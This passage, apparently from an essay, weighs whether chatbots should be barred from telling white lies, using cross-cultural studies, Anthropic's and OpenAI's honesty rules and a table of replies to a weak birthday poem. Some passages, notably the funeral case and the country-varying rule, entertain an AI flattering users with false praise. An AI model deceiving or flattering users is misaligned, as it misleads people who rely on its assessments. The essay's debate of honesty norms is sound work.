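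It is unclear whose standard a ban on white lies would impose. In an American study, *Selective (dis)honesty* (Cantarero and Białek, 2025), participants rated people who lied out of kindness as more moral than people who gave honest feedback. *Are liars ethical* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) likewise found that people can see such liars as more moral than honest people. Anthropic says it wants Claude to meet a substantially higher standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. The ban therefore departs from ordinary opinion in the United States too, though it could depart further in some countries than in others.

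Good evidence supports the third premise, since all three groups in the 2019 study found blunt truths less polite than white lies. But a system forbidden to lie doesn't have to be blunt. The premise counts against a ban only if tactful truths also break the norm, and the vignette studies can't show this because most offered only a lie and a blunt truth.

A defender of white lies could reply that tact doesn't always help. Where everyone praises a friend's poem, someone who praises only the second verse implies that the rest is weak. An honest speaker can't entirely avoid this problem, and it may be worse where praise is more automatic.

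Some polite formulas may not be deceptive. Anthropic allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that Claude is speaking within the practice. By the same reasoning, an AI system could use a courtesy that both sides know is a formality, such as an offer made as part of *taarof*. A single rule against deceiving people could therefore permit such an offer in Tehran but forbid it in Toronto, where the listener might take it literally.

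### From judging a lie to being told one

Both arguments rely on studies in which people judged lies that one person told another. Those judgments may be a poor guide to what an AI system should do, for three reasons.

First, people may approve of a lie they wouldn't want to hear. Cantarero and Białek tested this with nearly 900 Americans, according to Science in Poland's *We value honesty but consider 'prosocial liars' more moral, study finds*. Participants read about people giving feedback to two cooks whose dishes had failed, one who took criticism well and one who took it badly. Participants judged those who overpraised the food more moral, but 70% chose the honest evaluator for themselves, according to Nautilus' *When Liars Are Perceived as More Moral*.

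Participants also preferred honest evaluators for other people in general, but were more inclined to choose a kind liar for someone vulnerable. This supports varying the rule by person more than by country. Such a rule would require a lot of information about each person. Participants learned from the story how each cook took criticism, whereas a chatbot would have to guess from a few messages.

Vignette ratings may therefore overstate how much people want an AI system to flatter them. However, 30% is a large minority, and some of the 70% may like honesty less when they receive it. The participants were also all American, and the gap between the lies people approve of and the lies they want to hear might be smaller or larger among Chinese adults.

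The second reason is that someone can approve of a particular white lie and still prefer a speaker who never lies. A speaker who tells white lies has to judge each time whether the lie will do harm, and will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose that a harmless white lie about a poem is worth 1 point to the listener, while a harmful one costs 20 because the listener then pays to have the poems printed. If *p* is the share of lies that turn out to be harmful, white lies do more good than harm only if:

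$$(1 - p) \times 1 > p \times 20$$

If a harmless white lie does 1 point of good and a harmful one does 20 points of harm, allowing white lies does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 21 is harmful. A person who would excuse 20 of 21 lies can therefore reasonably want a system that tells none of them. If a harmful lie does only 3 points of harm, the limit rises to one in four. The argument is also much weaker when the speaker knows that the listener has nothing left to decide.

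The third reason is that the characters in the vignettes are human. Lin will see her aunt again, and her aunt knows her well enough to guess how sincere Lin's praise is. If Lin said she disliked the sweater, her aunt might also think Lin didn't care about her. Criticism from a chatbot seems less likely to feel like rejection, which would remove one of the main reasons for a white lie. But it might hurt just as much for users who treat a chatbot as a companion.

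The cross-cultural studies don't directly show what rule an AI should follow on white lies, because the liars in their stories are people. Chinese adults' greater tolerance of white lies might extend to AI systems only on trivial matters, or not at all. To find out, researchers could give adults in several countries the same story about a gift or a poem, with a friend replying in some versions and an AI system in others. They should also ask participants which reply they would want for themselves.

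### A poor poem in Shanghai, Toronto and Berlin

Suppose three women, in Shanghai, Toronto and Berlin, have each written a poem for her mother's birthday. Each poem has one good line, but the rhymes are forced and the last verse makes little sense. Each woman asks a chatbot, "Is it good?" The table compares a ban on white lies, like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, with a rule that follows the average opinion in each country.

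| Reply | Ban on white lies | Rule that varies by country |
|---|---|---|
| "It's wonderful. Don't change a word." | Forbidden | Allowed in Shanghai, forbidden in Berlin, unclear in Toronto |
| "The line about the oranges is lovely," and nothing more | Forbidden if it suggests that the whole poem is good | The same as for the first reply |
| "The line about the oranges is the best part. The last verse is hard to follow because the rhymes are forced. Shall we rework it?" | Allowed | Allowed |
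| "Would you like suggestions, or is it going in the card tonight?" | Allowed as a first reply | Allowed |
| "No, it's a bad poem." | Honest but tactless | Most defensible in Berlin |

The second reply contains no lie, but OpenAI used a similar one as an example of breaking its rule against flattery. A user asks about a haiku that describes a fast-food meal in a hotel room and ignores the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The unacceptable reply praises the imagery and doesn't mention the pattern. The acceptable reply is just as warm, but it suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions the pattern, noting that a modern haiku doesn't have to follow it.

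There is little evidence for the last column. The 2019 and 2022 studies have conflicting results for Canadians, so it is unclear which rule Toronto should have. The rule for Berlin would be based on the views of 20 young Germans living in Canada. In Shanghai, the relaxed rule would suit a student better than someone her grandmother's age.

A ban still leaves room for differences in wording. The woman in Toronto might take "You might want to look at the last verse again" to mean that the verse is weak, while the woman in Berlin might think that it is fine and any changes are optional. If so, the chatbot would have to be more direct in Berlin to give both women the same accurate impression. This is the best case for cultural variation, because the chatbot would adapt to each listener without deceiving her. But Germans' directness is mostly a matter of reputation, so the chatbot should go by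 how each woman writes.

Any of the three could also write, "I'm reading it aloud in ten minutes, so just tell me it's great." Both companies' rules then allow the chatbot to say it's great, OpenAI's because the instruction is explicit and Anthropic's because the praise is not a sincere assertion. Living in Shanghai would not have been enough under the 2025 Spec, because a user's location is at most an implicit request.

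The woman in Toronto may not take much comfort in praise she has asked for, because a white lie works only if the listener believes it. A standing instruction comes closer to a real white lie. Suppose she tells the chatbot in March to praise everything she writes, and by June she has forgotten and believes the praise. Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. She consented in March, but she might well object in June if she was about to pay for 500 printed copies.

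The ban looks least attractive when the truth can no longer help. Suppose the poem was for a funeral, and the woman has already read it aloud and asks that evening whether it was good. The chatbot can truthfully say that the line about the oranges was beautiful and that her love for her mother was clear. If she presses, it can only admit that the poem was weak or decline to judge it, and she will probably understand what declining means. Many people would tell her it was good. A rule that varied by country would not handle this case well, because the reason for lying to her is the funeral, wherever it takes place.
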